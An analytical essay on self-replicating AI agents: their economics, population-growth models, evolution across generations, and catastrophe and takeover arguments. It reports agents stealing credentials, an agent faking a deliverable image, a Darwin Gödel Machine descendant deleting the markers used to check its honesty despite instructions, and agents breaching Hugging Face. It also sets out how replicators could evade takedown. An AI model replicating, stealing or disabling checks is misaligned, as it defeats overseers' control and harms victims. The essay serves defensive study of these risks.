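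The agent would also do better if it could recognise and withhold its own bad work, but current systems are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the finished files and assessed whether a client would accept them. It approved 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators approved 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was misshapen. An agent that relied on such a judge would, at best, send out about two bad deliverables for every good one.

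Later models have done well on parts of other jobs without reaching a professional standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models, including these two newer ones, and that none met its standard for employees. These tests measure the quality of work, but an agent could support itself with mediocre work if the work were cheap enough.

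Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent doesn't have to be good at everything, since making a profit in one narrow field or for part of the time would be enough. They cite a developer's report of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week, and a cost of roughly a dollar an hour for running one cheap model. At that price, a full week would cost about 168 dollars, leaving about 32 dollars for everything else. A niche like this would support one agent more easily than a growing lineage, because a thousand copies writing similar posts would compete for the same readers.

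An agent can also avoid most of its costs by stealing. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes an agent that steals people's credentials for commercial AI services, so the victims pay for its model. Theft makes the break-even condition easy to meet, but it probably shortens the time a copy can run, because a victim who notices the charges will close the account.

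### Who keeps the money

Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide what the offspring earn. In the first, each copy has its own wallet and keeps all its revenue, which leaves the developer with neither income nor control. In the second, all the copies pay into and draw from one shared wallet that the developer sets up. In the third, each copy covers its own costs from a private wallet and pays part of any surplus above a set level, much like a tax, into another wallet that it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the second or third arrangement at first, because both bring them money.

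The choice also affects how the population grows. With a shared wallet, a copy that earns too little one week can keep running on the others' earnings, but the developer can stop every copy by withdrawing the funds. Copies with independent wallets run out of money one at a time, and nobody can cut off all their funds at once. The tax slows the lineage's growth by leaving each copy with less to spend on offspring, but the copies could keep running if the developer abandoned them.

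### Births and removals

Qu and colleagues write that a lineage persists when it brings new working copies online faster than it loses them to takedowns. They don't develop this condition, but its consequences can be worked out with a birth-death process, a standard model in population biology.

Suppose that each copy produces new working copies at an average rate of λ per day and that takedowns remove each copy at a rate of μ per day. A host that shuts down a copy for not paying its bill counts as a takedown too. In the simplest version, the rates never change and each copy's fate is independent of the others'. A copy then lasts 1/μ days on average and produces λ offspring on each of them, so the reproduction number is

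$$R = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}.$$

If R is above 1, the expected population grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / (λ − μ) days. If R is below 1, it shrinks.

Even when R is above 1, a line that starts from one copy may die out by chance, because a takedown may remove the first copy before it has any offspring. Call the probability of eventual extinction q. The first thing to happen to the copy is either a takedown, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or a birth, with probability λ/(λ + μ). A takedown ends the line. After a birth there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which happens with probability q². So

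$$q = \frac{\mu}{\lambda + \mu} + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}\,q^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ = 1/R. When R exceeds 1, the probability that the line dies out is the smaller solution, 1/R. A population that starts from n copies dies out with probability (1/R)ⁿ, because all n lines have to die out.

If each copy of an agent makes an average of two new copies a day and the takedown rate is one per copy per day, R is 2 and the population doubles about every 17 hours. A line that starts from one copy has a 50 per cent chance of dying out, but for ten copies the chance is only about 0.1 per cent. Most lines that die out do so early, with about 39 per cent of single-copy lines gone after one day and 46 per cent after two. Those that survive the first week contain about 2,200 copies on average. Taking down one copy can therefore end a lineage on the first day but would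 hardly affect it a week later.

### How many births must defenders block?

Defenders can lower R by removing copies faster or by preventing new ones from starting. If they block a share b of all births, R falls to R(1 − b). Growth ends once this is below 1, which requires

$$b > 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

If each copy makes an average of two more over its lifetime (R = 2), defenders have to block more than half of all new copies to make the population shrink. The threshold, 1 − 1/R, rises to 80 per cent for R = 5 and 90 per cent for R = 10. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of a population must be immune before a disease stops spreading.

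Defenders therefore don't have to stop every copy, but if they push the birth rate only slightly below the death rate, the population dies out slowly. If they block 60 per cent of births in the example, the birth rate falls from 2 a day to 0.8, and the population halves about every three and a half days. A newly released agent would still give rise to five copies on average, including itself, before its line died out. Somebody who released a new agent every day would keep about five copies running at any time.

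If controls by cloud companies, platforms and governments push R below 1, the threshold for growth, each lineage dies out and the population lasts only as long as people keep releasing new agents. Such controls can therefore do more than make the agents rarer, contrary to the claim by Qu and colleagues that control "affects prevalence, not existence". Qu and colleagues are right, however, that agents can spread across several providers and countries.

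R is hard to estimate for a real agent because nobody appears to have measured both rates outside a laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in late 2025 UK AISI thought replication was unlikely to succeed under real conditions, partly because models struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. Difficulty gaining access lowers λ, and difficulty keeping it raises μ.

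### How fast could copies spread?

Palisade released a public simulator alongside its replication tests. The simulator uses the times and success rates from those tests, chains the copies together and assumes an unlimited supply of targets, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which is nearly 14 doublings, or one doubling about every 53 minutes.

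Palisade's researchers call this an upper limit, and it is a very generous one. After another twelve hours at the same rate, there would be 169 million copies. If each needed two H100 processors, like the Qwen model that Opus installed in the tests, they would need far more H100s than exist. The simulation also seems to assume that every copy replicates as well as Opus, although the copies in the tests ran on the weaker Qwen.

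Zhou and Freeman estimate much slower growth for small models on household devices. Digital Trends gives their figure as roughly one doubling a day, but Zhou and Freeman write of "a doubling time of days". They estimate that set-up takes from 28 hours for the smaller model to 150 hours for the larger, which supports the longer doubling time. If every copy made one other in that time and nobody removed any, the population would double every 1.2 to 6.3 days.

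At 28 hours per doubling, a single copy could grow to two million in less than four weeks, or about 21 doublings, if targets are plentiful and nobody interferes. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years of work even at 28 hours each. That total is correct but misleading about the delay, because the copies work in parallel and their number keeps growing.

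A slow replicator may be easier to outrun than a fast one, but this depends on how long each copy lasts. Suppose that a copy needs a time T to make another and then starts on the next, with takedowns arriving at random at the rate μ. It survives long enough to finish its first offspring with probability e^(−μT), its second with probability e^(−2μT), and so on. Adding these up gives

$$R = \frac{1}{e^{\mu T} - 1},$$

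which is above 1 only if the average life of a copy exceeds about 1.44 times T.

| Time to make one copy | Average life needed for growth | R if copies last 30 days on average | Share of births to block in that case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53 minutes | 76 minutes | about 815 | 99.9% |
| 28 hours | 40 hours | 25 | 96% |
| 51 hours | 3.1 days | 14 | 93% |
| 71 hours | 4.3 days | 10 | 90% |
| 150 hours | 9.0 days | 4.3 | 77% |

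These values are optimistic for the replicator because they assume every attempt succeeds. Still, owners rarely check a television box for intruders, so a copy there might well last a month. Even the slowest replicator in the table would then have an R above 4. Its slowness gives defenders time to prepare, but the population won't necessarily die out by itself. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) likewise reports that the network could keep growing, though more slowly than some conventional malware, if infected devices infected enough others.

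*The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control, that grew from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to over 10 million in 2025. That is about seven doublings in roughly two years, or one every three or four months. The botnet became this large even though it grew at a rate far below either estimate. The people who ran it may not have wanted it to grow as fast as possible, so its growth rate is not an upper limit for AI agents.

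### Running out of machines

Exponential growth can't continue once suitable machines become scarce. Suppose that there are K vulnerable machines, that copies try them at random and that each machine has room for one copy. Attempts on occupied machines fail, so with N copies running, the birth rate per copy falls to λ(1 − N/K). The population stops growing when this equals the takedown rate, which happens at

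$$N = K\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right).$$

With R = 2, copies would occupy half the machines indefinitely. Takedowns would continue, but new copies would move into the freed machines.

If each takedown also fixes the flaw that let the copy in, the number of vulnerable machines falls, and the population of copies rises, peaks and dies out. With R = 2, about 80 per cent of the machines would host a copy at some point, but the population would not grow if defenders fixed more than half of the machines before the first copy arrived.

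If defenders remove an intruder from a machine but leave the machine vulnerable, someone else can take it over. Jacobs reports that after American authorities acted against one botnet in 2025, criminal groups quickly recruited up to 95,000 of the freed devices, more than a quarter of them into a rival network called Aisuru.

Replicating agents would compete for machines. A reader commenting on the post *Personality self-replicators* predicts that agents which copy only their files would multiply quickly and with few resources, and would fill a niche and its neighbours to capacity as soon as it could support a few of them. Wasburne, who trained as a theoretical biologist, cites a rule from ecology that when species compete for the same scarce resource, the one that can still replicate when the resource is scarcest drives out the others. He applies the rule to AI tools competing for customers,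 and expects it to favour small, specialised models with low running costs. If the rule also holds for replicating agents, a crowded population would come to consist of those that can survive on the least hardware or income, which needn't be the most capable.

### Copies that share a fate

The simple model treats births and takedowns as independent events, so a blocked birth stays blocked and removing one copy has no effect on the rest. These assumptions can't be relied on for AI agents.

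A machine that resists one copy can still be infected by a later one. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) quotes a description of an AI worm whose copies retry machines that resisted earlier ones, each reasoning afresh about how to get in. If a defence stops 90 per cent of attempts and ten copies try the same machine, at least one gets in about 65 per cent of the time, assuming their chances are independent. The share b in the blocking formula must therefore be the share of births prevented, because a defence that stops half of all attempts may prevent far fewer than half of all births.

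Shared dependencies help defenders. The 0.1 per cent chance of extinction for ten copies assumes that each copy's line survives or dies out independently of the others. If all ten reached their model through one account, and the provider had a 2 per cent chance of closing it on any given day, they would have a 45 per cent chance of losing access within a month. A lineage that never spread beyond that account would eventually end, however high its R. Copies that all entered through the same flaw, or that all download their weights from one library, are vulnerable in a similar way.

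A replicator could reduce this risk by spreading its copies across different hosts, models and sources of money. This would take time and money, and some combinations of machine and model might not work. Zhou and Freeman's small replicators would have no central point to switch off, but they might still all depend on the same flaw, which a single update could close.

### Defenders who speed up or fall behind

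Takedown rates also change as the population grows. TechRadar reports that Anthropic thinks an AI worm has to trade stealth against speed and that this helps defenders. A fast-growing population would produce more of the large transfers and unusual traffic that reveal copies, so defenders would learn to recognise it sooner. If μ rises with the number of copies, growth stops at the size where μ reaches λ. In the example with two births per copy per day, growth stops when defenders have doubled their initial takedown rate.

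Defenders could also fall behind. Suppose they can remove at most 500 copies a day because a person has to investigate each case. If each copy produces two more a day, a population of 100 adds 200 a day, which the defenders can handle. At 250 copies, births reach the defenders' limit, and above that the population grows even when they remove as many as they can. The takedown rate per copy then falls as the population grows, whereas it rises when defenders learn quickly.

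In that case a short delay can decide the outcome. If each copy makes two others a day on average, there will be about 55 copies after two days without any takedowns and about 400 after three. Defenders who can remove 500 a day would probably succeed if they started after two days. After three, the copies would be making about 800 more a day, so defenders would need to automate their removals or find something that many of the copies share.

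## Offspring that differ from their parents

In the growth calculations so far, every copy in a lineage is equally good at surviving and at making more copies. If offspring differ from their parents, both abilities can change from one generation to the next. Their other behaviour can change too, including whether they keep to the limits people set for the first agent.

Copying becomes evolution when offspring vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Suppose each agent of one version makes two working copies per generation, and each agent of another makes 1.5 on average. If both versions start with a single agent, the tenth generation will have 1,024 agents of the first version and about 58 of the second. This can happen without anyone choosing the first version or knowing that there are two. But if the first version's advantage came from luck, such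 as running on a well-hidden machine, its offspring would not inherit the advantage and its lead would not keep growing.

### What an agent can pass on

An agent can pass on its code, its prompts, its notes on what has worked, and its skills (reusable procedures made of text and code). If it can train a model, it can also pass on altered weights.

Designs differ in what a parent passes to its offspring. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), a preprint about a design for personal agents called OurArk, divides an agent into a "body" and a private state. A child inherits the body, which contains code, prompts, skills, policies and tests, but not the private state, which contains memories, credentials and logs. The self-sovereign agents of Qu and colleagues also pass on their memory and keys.

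In most of biology, learning isn't passed on through genes. When an animal learns to open a latch, its young have to learn the skill by watching it or work it out themselves. An agent that works out how to install a model on an unfamiliar machine can write the solution into a file, and every later copy can use it from the start. Digital Trends compares this to the naturalist Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives. An agent can just as easily pass on a mistaken note, or one that an outsider tricked it into writing.

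Anthropic tried this kind of inheritance with Qwen3.5-9B, the small model from its hardware tests. According to Digital Trends, the model's success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation as instances read notes left by earlier ones.

The article does not give the task, the number of runs or a result for instances without notes, so it is hard to know how reliable the figures are. With 20 runs in each generation, chance would rarely produce such a large rise, but with 10, chance would be harder to rule out. A comparison group without notes would show how much of the gain came from inheritance. A test on a different task would show whether the notes were useful there or only described one test environment.

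If the same improvement in success rate applied to attempts at making a copy, the birth rate would rise by a factor of 0.84/0.45, or about 1.9. A lineage with R = 0.6 would then reach about 1.1, so it would grow instead of dying out.

Agents that are not parent and child can also pass notes to each other. Digital Trends points to this year's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents left notes for one another. If an agent picked up a trait this way, a record of its parentage alone would not show where the trait came from.

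Inheritance through weights takes more work. A LessWrong post on a *persona self replication experiment* describes an attempt with a persona, a consistent character that a model can take on. The researchers gave the persona a more capable model as a helper and access to services that train models on new examples. The persona then directed the training of an ordinary GPT-4o to take on the same character. It did the same with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though the likeness was weaker. The training worked better when the persona specified what to preserve than when the researchers selected it. A lineage might therefore be able to move to another developer's model, but the move would introduce differences.

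### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine, an older theoretical proposal, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Zhao and Zhao note that newer systems test their changes instead. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint of the same name.

It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to repair software, and keeps an archive of working versions. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have had few offspring. The parent examines records of its earlier attempts at tasks, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code. The system then tests the child on a benchmark and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code. The language model stays the same, so the children differ only in the code around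 it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files. Keeping an archive seems to have helped, because some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. Scores improved much less in a comparison run that always built on the latest version.

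All the conditions for evolution hold here, but the researchers' software chooses the parents and runs the children. No agent has to find a machine or pay for one, and an agent the software doesn't choose cannot reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that inherited edits can accumulate into a better agent, but not that such agents could evolve on their own.

### Births that depend on tests

OurArk puts a check before each birth. A separate program, Genesis, creates the child from a parent, a name and a mission that a person has selected. It works in six steps:

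1. Genesis checks that the parent's files contain no unrecorded changes, notes the exact version, and works out which files and outside software make up the body.
2. It copies those files and replaces the parent's name and other identifying text.
3. It writes the child's identity, mission and generation number, with a permanent reference to the parent.
4. It sets up a separate version history for the child.
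5. It installs the outside software and runs the tests that the child inherited. If any test fails, or if testing leaves unexpected changes in the files, the process stops.
6. It records the birth as a saved version with its own identifier, then adds that identifier to the record of descent.

Zhao and Zhao report a line of four agents, each with abilities its parent lacked. The second could take in later changes from its parent, the third could work through a list of tasks, and the fourth, Enoch, could propose and test changes to its own body. Ideas for these changes may come from the user, past work, the parent or unrelated agents. A person decides whether to adopt each change, and Enoch returns to its previous version if an update fails its health checks.

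Genesis passed all 29 of its tests and Enoch all 753. The tests mostly use simulated services, and none needs a live language model, so they are evidence that the software runs, but not that the agents behave well. Each agent in the line had at most one recorded child, and the developers shaped every step, so there was no selection between competing offspring.

Dalek, Xie's design based on von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, goes further by letting the agent inherit the machinery of reproduction. A language model writes a new capability, and a compiler (a program that turns source code into a working form) accepts or rejects it. Xie separates the two so that the model doesn't check its own work. The machine adds an accepted capability to its description, from which it builds its offspring. The description also covers the constructor, the copier and the runtime (the software that enforces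 the machine's rules), so a parent can give its child revised versions of all three. The parent's own rules stay fixed while it builds the child.

Xie reports a run on one computer, with files standing in for a network, that began with a single task and reached a third generation. For later generations, Xie relies on a proof by induction that if the first machine is valid and every permitted change turns one valid machine into another, all its descendants are valid. A machine counts as valid if it still belongs to the same class and can build a successor. Even if the proof holds, then, it doesn't guarantee that descendants will keep to any limit on what they do.

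### Agents under market pressure

An agent's earnings, rather than its benchmark score, can determine whether it reproduces. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024), a short paper written in 2022, describes an early version that used no language model. Its smart contracts create branching pictures and sell them as digital collectibles. A contract's genome, a small set of stored values, determines the picture. Once a contract has earned enough of Ethereum's currency, it can copy itself with a random change to the genome, so contracts with popular pictures should leave more offspring.

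A smart contract cannot start a transaction, so someone outside it has to trigger each step. The contract pays that person slightly more than the step cost them. Masumori and colleagues ran the system on a test network, where it reached 225 agents, and planned to move it to the main network. Test-network currency has no real value, so buyers' choices there are weak evidence of how the agents would fare in a market.

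Spore.fun used a similar scheme with language models and real money. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a provider of decentralised computing, launched it on 25 December 2024 under the rule that "AI must be created only by AI". *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied it using public posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its developers.

Each agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. When created, the agent issued a meme coin, a token whose price depends mostly on online attention, and began promoting it on the social network X. The money it raised paid for its computing. If the coin's total value reached 500,000 dollars, the agent could reproduce. The software then created a wallet and a coin for a child and copied the parent's genome, a file of settings such as how often to post.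 The design called for random changes to this file. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to send its remaining money to a common fund and shut itself down.

The number of births in each generation allows a rough estimate of how many offspring each agent had:

| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
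| 3 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The population grew for two generations and then shrank. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its coin had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

The agents probably did not adapt to their market in this time. Hu and Rong found that waves of speculation affected an agent's prospects more than anything in its original design did. When survival depends mostly on this kind of luck, useful differences have little chance to accumulate.

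The clearest adaptation came from the developers. Traders known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new coins and bought up the initial supply as soon as a coin appeared, which wiped out one generation. The developers first had the agents spread their money over seven candidate coins. After legitimate buyers complained, the developers switched to launching candidates at random and publishing the address only of a coin whose early trading looked normal. Hu and Rong describe this as an evolutionary arms race, although the developers wrote the defences themselves.

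### What inherited tests can guarantee

Passing its inherited tests shows only that a child met those checks, under those conditions, at birth. For ordinary code this can be strong evidence. A test can confirm, for example, that a payment function rejects a sum above a fixed limit. But Genesis changes names by replacing text, without analysing the structure of the code, and Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their tests cannot guarantee that every altered file still means what it should.

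Tests are weaker when the behaviour depends on a language model, because the same prompt can produce different responses. A child that breaks a rule in 1 per cent of cases has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 independent trials. Tests at birth also cannot catch later changes. In OurArk, a child starts with an empty memory, which then fills with material that its parent's tests never covered.

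The tests are also part of the body, so an edit can remove a rule together with its test. In OurArk, the main protection against this is the person who approves changes. Zhao and Zhao say that the component that makes edits has wider file access than it should in real use, and that someone could alter the records of descent without leaving a trace. They have not measured how much work the reviews take. If 1,000 agents each proposed one change a day and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would occupy about 21 people full time.

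A parent's safety fixes don't automatically reach its existing descendants. An OurArk child can inspect its parent's later changes and adopt or decline them. Zhao and Zhao cite research that found software projects seldom exchanged changes after splitting from a common original. If this also holds for agents, a developer who discovers a dangerous fault would have to repair each branch separately.

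A rule is safer if it is stored where reproduction doesn't alter it. In the Ethereum system, each agent stores its own genome but uses the functions of a shared contract, so a mutation in the genome cannot remove a limit written into those functions. Dalek has less of this protection because almost everything except the host's basic services can be revised. Xie argues that supervision could still continue across generations, because each change would either preserve the points where people can intervene or leave a record that it altered them. Such a record would help only if somebody acted on it. The argument also doesn't cover files and network connections that a component uses directly, because these don't appear in the machine's history.

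### How a lineage loses a constraint

A constraint can disappear by accident. An agent might shorten its instructions to save space and drop a sentence that rarely mattered, or rewrite a tool and omit one of its checks. If each generation has a probability ε of losing the constraint unnoticed, and nothing restores it, the probability that a line of descent still has it after n generations is

$$P_n = (1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

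| Chance of loss per generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Tests that catch nine out of ten losses of the constraint would move a lineage from the second row to the third. That is a large improvement, but in a population with many lineages, some would still lose the constraint.

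Selection can then spread the loss. Suppose one agent in 1,000 lacks a spending limit and therefore leaves 20 per cent more offspring than the others. The ratio of agents without a limit to agents with one grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, so the two groups are equal in size after about 38 generations. No agent has to intend this, and further accidental losses would speed it up.

The same reasoning can also favour a constraint. If dropping the limit raises an agent's birth rate by 20 per cent but doubles its takedown rate, its reproduction number falls by 40 per cent and agents that keep the limit have the advantage. This effect depends on hosts, customers and authorities noticing violations and responding to them, so it does not protect a constraint that nobody outside the lineage can observe.

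### Drift in practice

An agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine removed a check on itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had asked the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have used tools they had not used. The scoring software detected false claims using markers that the agent's code logged whenever it really used a tool. One descendant scored highly because it had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the fault remained. The researchers discovered this by looking through the recorded changes. This single case does not show how often such edits occur, but it is direct evidence that selecting for a score can favour an agent that disables the measurement.

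The evidence from Spore.fun is more ambiguous. The original agent's two children, Adam and Eve, started with identical genomes and ran separately for about two weeks. A developer then proposed adding suggestions from people, called "community DNA", to their offspring. Adam's posted reply rejected any features for human interaction in its line, while Eve's welcomed the idea. Tong turned these replies into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would launch coins quickly and without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept human proposals and set aside fixed shares of their money.

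Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different memories rather than to any intention. That is plausible, since the genome and the model were the same. But a language model can give different answers even with the same memory, so one reply from each agent is not enough to tell whether experience or chance caused the difference. Asking several copies of each agent the same question many times would have tested this. The 17,214 posts that Hu and Rong collected came from the original agent, so there is even less evidence about its children.

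They also describe a simpler way for behaviour to change. The agents stored every reply they received and used them to write new posts. Some users repeated an insult until an agent began to use it. The agent's code and weights had not changed, so tests of the code would not have revealed the problem. If its offspring had inherited the memory, they could have inherited the insult too.

*Personality self-replicators* warns that evolution could make agents that copy only their files a fast-growing threat once they have gained a foothold, though its author doesn't think they are likely to threaten humanity's existence. This is conjecture, because Spore.fun lasted five generations and OurArk's line had four agents, which is too few to show where such changes would lead over many generations.

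People kept control of Spore.fun despite its rule against human creators. The developers had a kill switch that could shut down any agent. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number from accounts that used its API, so X could stop an agent from posting without access to the sealed processor running it.

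## Could replicating agents cause a catastrophe?

In this debate, a catastrophe means deaths on a huge scale or a lasting loss of human control over systems that societies depend on. Some researchers fear that replicating agents could cause one. Others expect the agents to be more like a new kind of computer virus, which would cost a lot of money without threatening civilisation. According to Geo News, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, said that nobody yet knows how likely autonomous spread is. Without a reliable estimate, the best way to judge the danger is to examine what each argument for it assumes.

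### Losing the ability to shut them down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", according to The Korea Times. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, had earlier predicted after his group's replication tests that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", since its copies could be running on thousands of machines, according to Futurism.

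The argument has three premises:

1. An agent can place working copies on machines that belong to many owners in many countries.
2. No person or authority controls all these machines, or anything else that every copy needs.
3. Copies that survive a partial shutdown can replace the ones that defenders removed.

It follows that nobody can turn the whole population off for good.

The history of malware gives this some support. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a large malware operation, but it was spreading again within a year. A population of agents might be even harder to remove if it split into separate groups. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with its own accounts, hosts and security habits, and that authorities have a 90 per cent chance of eliminating each group within a year. They would expect to eliminate 90 groups, but their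 chance of eliminating all 100 would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent.

This calculation works only if the groups fail independently, and that assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Separate groups may rely on the same model provider or the same flaw. Copies of one model also tend to make similar choices, so investigators who learn how one group hides could probably find others.

Ten surviving groups would recover only if their reproduction number were still above 1 after defenders had learned their methods. Human criminals could rebuild Emotet, but agents without human help would have to rebuild their own numbers.

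Even if all the premises are true, they imply only that the agents would persist, and people have lived with computer viruses for decades. Zhou and Freeman expect a future "awash with agents", some of them outside human control, and advise preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay" (quoted in Cybernews, *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*). Such a future would be a serious problem, but it would be a catastrophe only if the surviving copies could do enormous harm.

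### A large rogue population

One way to get from persistence to catastrophe is through numbers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, published a "Rogue Replication Threat Model" in 2024, in which agents earn money, buy or steal computing power and form a large population. For this to end in catastrophe, five things have to happen:

1. A capable model gets outside its developer's control, because somebody steals or publishes its weights or because an agent copies them out.
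2. Agents running on the model earn or steal enough to obtain machines.
3. They install working copies on these machines, and the copies do the same.
4. The copies avoid removal for long enough to become numerous.
5. The population uses its combined labour and resources to do catastrophic harm.

UK AISI's RepliBench covers four areas that roughly match the first four steps. It doesn't test the fifth, so even a perfect score would leave the size of the harm unknown.

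The cost of building a large population of agents gives some idea of how hard it would be. This table estimates that cost using the rental prices in Palisade's paper.

| Copies running all year | Two H100s each | One older processor each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $44–70 million | $9–18 million |
| 100,000 | $4.4–7 billion | $0.9–1.8 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $44–70 billion | $9–18 billion |

A successful criminal operation could probably afford a population of 1,000 agents, but 100,000 would require the revenue of a large company. These cost estimates may be too high, because one running model can serve several agents at once, though shutting down a machine also removes every agent that shares it. Agents that steal computing power pay nothing for it, but they have to keep taking over machines as fast as the owners recover them.

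The step from a large population of agents to a catastrophe seems the weakest part of the argument, and some defenders of the scenario concede this. In one online exchange, a defender claimed only that rogue agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort, and agreed that a takeover would probably require much greater abilities, far more resources, or AI that armed forces had already put in important positions.

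This concession seems right, because 100,000 copies that each worked as well as a skilled person would have about as much labour as a very large company. Criminal organisations have done terrible damage with fewer people, but none has come close to controlling the world, and a rogue population would also face opponents who use AI. The danger would be much greater if the copies were far more capable than people, but then even a few might be dangerous, and the main problem would be their ability rather than their replication.

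### Natural selection among agents

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes an argument that doesn't require any agent to escape. He directs the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the freelance-work results. The argument has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures.
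2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it gains influence in ways that leave people worse off, whatever its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, gives the example of an AI that automates a task and leaves many people without jobs. This AI counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human.

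He illustrates the process with a story in which one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they do better on average, and other companies copy them. As the agents go months without an obvious mistake, people stop checking their work and give them bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Eventually the agents develop their own successors, and people lose influence over what those successors are like.

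In this scenario, companies copy the agents because it is profitable, so nobody needs to break into a machine or hide a copy. Takedowns aimed at escaped agents would not interrupt this copying.

Whether selection favours selfishness depends on how well people enforce their rules. If an offence brings in 1,000 dollars and has a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed 100,000 dollars to make it unprofitable. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, a penalty of just over 2,000 dollars is enough. Selection therefore favours cheating over honesty only where offences are hard to detect.

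Evolution also produces cooperation, as in ants. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the mechanisms behind human altruism may fail between AIs and people. Kinship, one of these mechanisms, might produce strong cooperation among copies of the same agent. They could be generous towards each other but still selfish towards people, which would be worse for people than if each copy acted alone.

The claim that natural selection will dominate is more doubtful. At present, people decide which models to train and which agents to deploy, so the process is more like breeding dogs than evolution in the wild, and breeders can select for obedience. Hendrycks also tells an optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable, in which one responsible laboratory supplies nearly all advanced AI and selection has little variation to work on. The actual situation is somewhere between his two stories,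 since a few companies train the leading models but a huge number of people write instructions for agents that run on them.

But human selection protects against selfish agents only to the extent that people can tell which agents are selfish. The Darwin Gödel Machine's software rewarded an agent that had removed the markers used to check its honesty, and a company that watches only profits could make the same mistake.

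Hendrycks also argues that evolution would be quick, with millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. The times reported so far suggest fewer. Over 80 years, agents that copied themselves every 53 minutes, the rate in Palisade's simulation, would go through about 800,000 generations. At 28 hours per copy, the shortest set-up time in Anthropic's estimate for household devices, there would be about 25,000. If an agent needed ten days to earn the price of a copy, there would be about 2,900. An agent can edit its files much faster than this, but selection can't act on an edit until it affects which agents survive. Even the slowest of these rates would still allow plenty of selection, since 2,900 human generations would take more than 70,000 years.

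Hendrycks calls his pessimistic story hypothetical and "far from certain". His argument is probably best read as describing a pressure that people would have to resist continually, not as showing that they will fail. He proposes ways to resist it, including better-designed motivations for AI agents, limits on what they can do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

### Making other harms worse

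Replication alone may hurt nobody, but it could help a person or agent that already wants to do harm. It increases the expected harm if the attacker has a dangerous plan, more copies would make that plan more likely to succeed, and the attacker could not get the same help more easily another way.

Attackers often have an easier option than self-replicating agents. An attacker with money can rent computers and run a thousand agents without teaching any of them to replicate. Other threats from AI agents don't require self-replication either. An expert quoted in Live Science thinks the realistic near-term danger is criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks, not a model that roams the internet by itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, written after its own agents broke into another company's systems, warns that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents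 that work together.

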